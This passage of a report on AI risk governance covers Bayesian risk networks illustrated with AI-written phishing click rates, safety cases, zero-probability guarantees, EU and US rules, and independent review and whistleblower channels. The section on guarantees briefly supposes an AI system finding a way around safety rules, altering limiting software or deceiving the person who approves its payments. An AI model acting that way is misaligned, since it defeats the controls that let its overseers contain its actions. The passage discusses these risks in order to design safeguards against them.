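4. Estimate the probabilities from tests, incident data and experts. The analyst can weight an expert's estimate as though it were a certain number of observed cases, so that real data gradually outweigh it.
5. Calculate the chance of each final state, from "low" to "intolerable", and recalculate when new evidence arrives.

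The analyst can also start from "intolerable" and work backward to find the developments most likely to lead there.

The paper illustrates the method with phishing. Its variables include the AI system's command of language, how believable the message is, and how well email filters detect it. The final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its evidence includes an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked a link in fully automated, AI-written messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

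These results show why the calculation should include defences. The table multiplies the click rates by the share of messages that get past the filter. The weaker filter, which catches 80% of messages, is hypothetical.

| Message | Clicks with the weaker filter | Clicks with the stronger filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| AI-written | 10.8% | 1.5% |

AI-written messages get fewer clicks with the stronger filter than ordinary messages get with the weaker one. A capability threshold would reflect the rise from 12% to 54% but not the change in defences. The calculation is rough because it assumes that messages that evade the filter are no more convincing than those it catches.

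Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration and don't use it to judge whether any AI system has crossed the threshold. The network ends when the employee opens the email, so an analyst would still have to estimate the damage that follows. "Intolerable" also needs to be defined in terms of harm, or the method will produce precise probabilities of a vaguely defined outcome. Larger networks quickly become hard to fill in. A variable with five causes, each with four possible states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. No standard method yet exists for turning test results into these probabilities, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, so for now the method is mainly useful for writing down what a threshold depends on.

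### Guarantees for the worst events

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. For these, they want developers to prove that an AI system is safe, while less extreme risks would call for probability estimates. They base this on a comparison of five fields, all of which combine the two approaches:

- Nuclear engineers must show that a reactor's core would survive a sudden loss of cooling water even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.
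- An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is.
- Banks face stress tests based on fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession.
- Cybersecurity teams score the severity of software flaws largely without considering how likely an attack is.
- The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probability estimates for certification because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from measurements or tests, though engineers may use probabilities to study new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries.

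Touzet and colleagues accept that current AI systems can't meet this standard. Nobody can test their parts separately or list every way they might fail. An AI system may also find a way around a safety rule, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

The demand for zero probability goes further than most of the examples given for it. A test that an aircraft can climb on one engine guarantees that it can survive the loss of the other, but the aircraft could still crash if both failed. A mathematical proof about an AI system would have a similar limit, because it would hold only if its assumptions about the world were correct.

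If regulators demanded complete proofs now, they would in effect ban the systems concerned. People who consider the danger extreme may welcome that, while others would object to losing the systems' benefits over an unproven risk. A developer could meet a narrower requirement today by assuming that its filter has failed completely and showing that the remaining safeguards still hold. It could also put hard limits on the system's surroundings, for example with payment software that never releases more than $10,000 without a person's approval. Such a limit works without predicting what the AI system will do, provided the system can't alter the software or deceive the person.

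### From a risk model to a safety case

If the developer in the earlier example used its risk model in a safety case, its main claim would be that the system adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The table splits this into four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence from the risk model | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The listed scenarios hold at least a quarter of the risk | The coverage statement and reasons for omissions | A serious incident of an unlisted kind |
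| With safeguards, they add at most 1 in 40,000 | The estimates and their ranges | A plausible input that takes them over the limit |
| The safeguards cut unlisted risk by at least as much | Steps that every known route shares | A route that avoids those steps |
| The developer would notice if this changed | The log of assumptions | Use of the system that nobody can monitor |

The third claim would be the hardest to support, and a safety case built only around the listed scenarios would probably leave it out.

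Touzet and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every smaller one. Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and they are independent. The chance that all four are true is then only 81%. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is right and 1 in 1,000 when it is wrong, the overall risk is

0.81 × 1/10,000 + 0.19 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/3,700

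This is nearly three times the limit, and most of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A risk model can show which claim contributes most to that uncertainty, although it doesn't remove it.

Nancy Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, so that failures no one has examined don't go unnoticed in a safety case. A developer could give this task to a second team and publish the strongest objection that team finds.

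### What the law requires

By December 2026, the EU, California and New York had all adopted rules that call for some account of severe AI risks. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. In the table, the entry for the Code is based on the text of Measure 1.1, and the other rows are based on summaries by Jackson and colleagues.

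| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 1.1 | Criteria for acceptable risk, with reasons | The largest acceptable probability |
| EU Code, Measure 3.3 | Risk modelling with "state of the art" methods | Which methods qualify |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds for catastrophic risk, and published risk assessments and safeguards | How likely a catastrophe may be |
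| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework for severe harms, and reports of critical incidents | How to estimate those harms |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out the most detailed process. Before putting a model on the market, a developer identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The developer also has to forecast when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. A signatory therefore needs something close to a risk model, but it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

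SB 53 covers catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. These figures specify how severe the harm must be but not what probability of it is acceptable, so two developers could accept very different chances of the same catastrophe.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the method open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by letting companies design their own risk management and giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report makes clear that California still has important choices to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Readers weighing the report's support for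 this approach should know that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The drawback is that a company could comply by clearly describing a weak method. Regulators could reduce this problem, without choosing a method themselves, by requiring every developer to report the likelihood and size of the harm, an uncertainty range, and the share of the risk its scenarios cover. This would at least let regulators compare developers and see which ones had no estimate.

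### Who builds the model and who checks it

Some participants in a workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to test, challenge or extend them. Developers know their systems best and can see how people use them. But they also benefit from a low risk estimate, and a reviewer who sees only the finished model may not notice what they left out. Having outsiders build the whole model would reduce this conflict of interest, but they would still depend on the developer for much of the evidence. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to build the model and for outsiders to estimate the most important inputs separately before seeing the developer's figures.

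The participants also warned that the same organisation shouldn't help a developer build a model and later audit it. SUBSAFE applies a similar principle by separating responsibility for design, for materials, and for building and testing, so that each can be checked independently. For AI, a regulator could assign reviewers at random from an approved pool, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient. The pool would have to be large enough, but few people understand both AI and subjects such as biological weapons, and regulators need such people too. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

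Review has little effect if nobody has to respond to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the other problems without saying so, but outsiders usually can't tell. The Belfer Center recommends formal rules for access, response and follow-up, like those in other industries.

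Somebody also has to combine results from different teams. Workshop participants suggested a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises many independent models. But they noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI panel could face the same pressure from governments and companies. It could reduce the effect by publishing each team's estimate alongside the agreed summary, so that readers can still see a high estimate that negotiators left out.

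### What to disclose and how to protect those who report

Because a detailed threat model can help attackers, the workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main conclusions and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. This is plausible for ransomware, whose steps are widely known, but for biological weapons the structure may be the most dangerous part, so what each audience sees should depend on the threat being modelled.

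Under tiered disclosure, the public also has to trust reviewers whose evidence it can't see. Reviewers could make that easier, without revealing how to carry out an attack, by publishing their verdict, the types of information they saw and any requests the developer refused.

A developer that discovers a new danger may hesitate to report it before a safeguard exists, since the report could lead to a lawsuit or damage its reputation. Workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for people and companies that report in good faith. Critics could object that these would let a company escape responsibility for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous. Protecting only the report, and not the decision to release, would answer much of this objection. The EU's Code takes a small step towards such protection by recognising that reporting a serious incident is not an admission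 of wrongdoing.

In aviation, NASA runs a reporting system for safety problems because companies were reluctant to share information directly with their regulator. The workshop participants wanted a similar independent body for AI. It would probably receive more reports than a regulator that can punish companies. But it could not order anyone to fix a problem, so reports of serious dangers would still have to reach someone who can.

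Employees may know about a risk that their company has left out of its risk model. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter consider existing legal protections for these employees inadequate. They recommend a dedicated channel at the EU's AI Office that accepts anonymous reports, sets deadlines for replies and explains how the law treats trade secrets. An employee could then report a missing scenario without first persuading the managers who approved the risk model.
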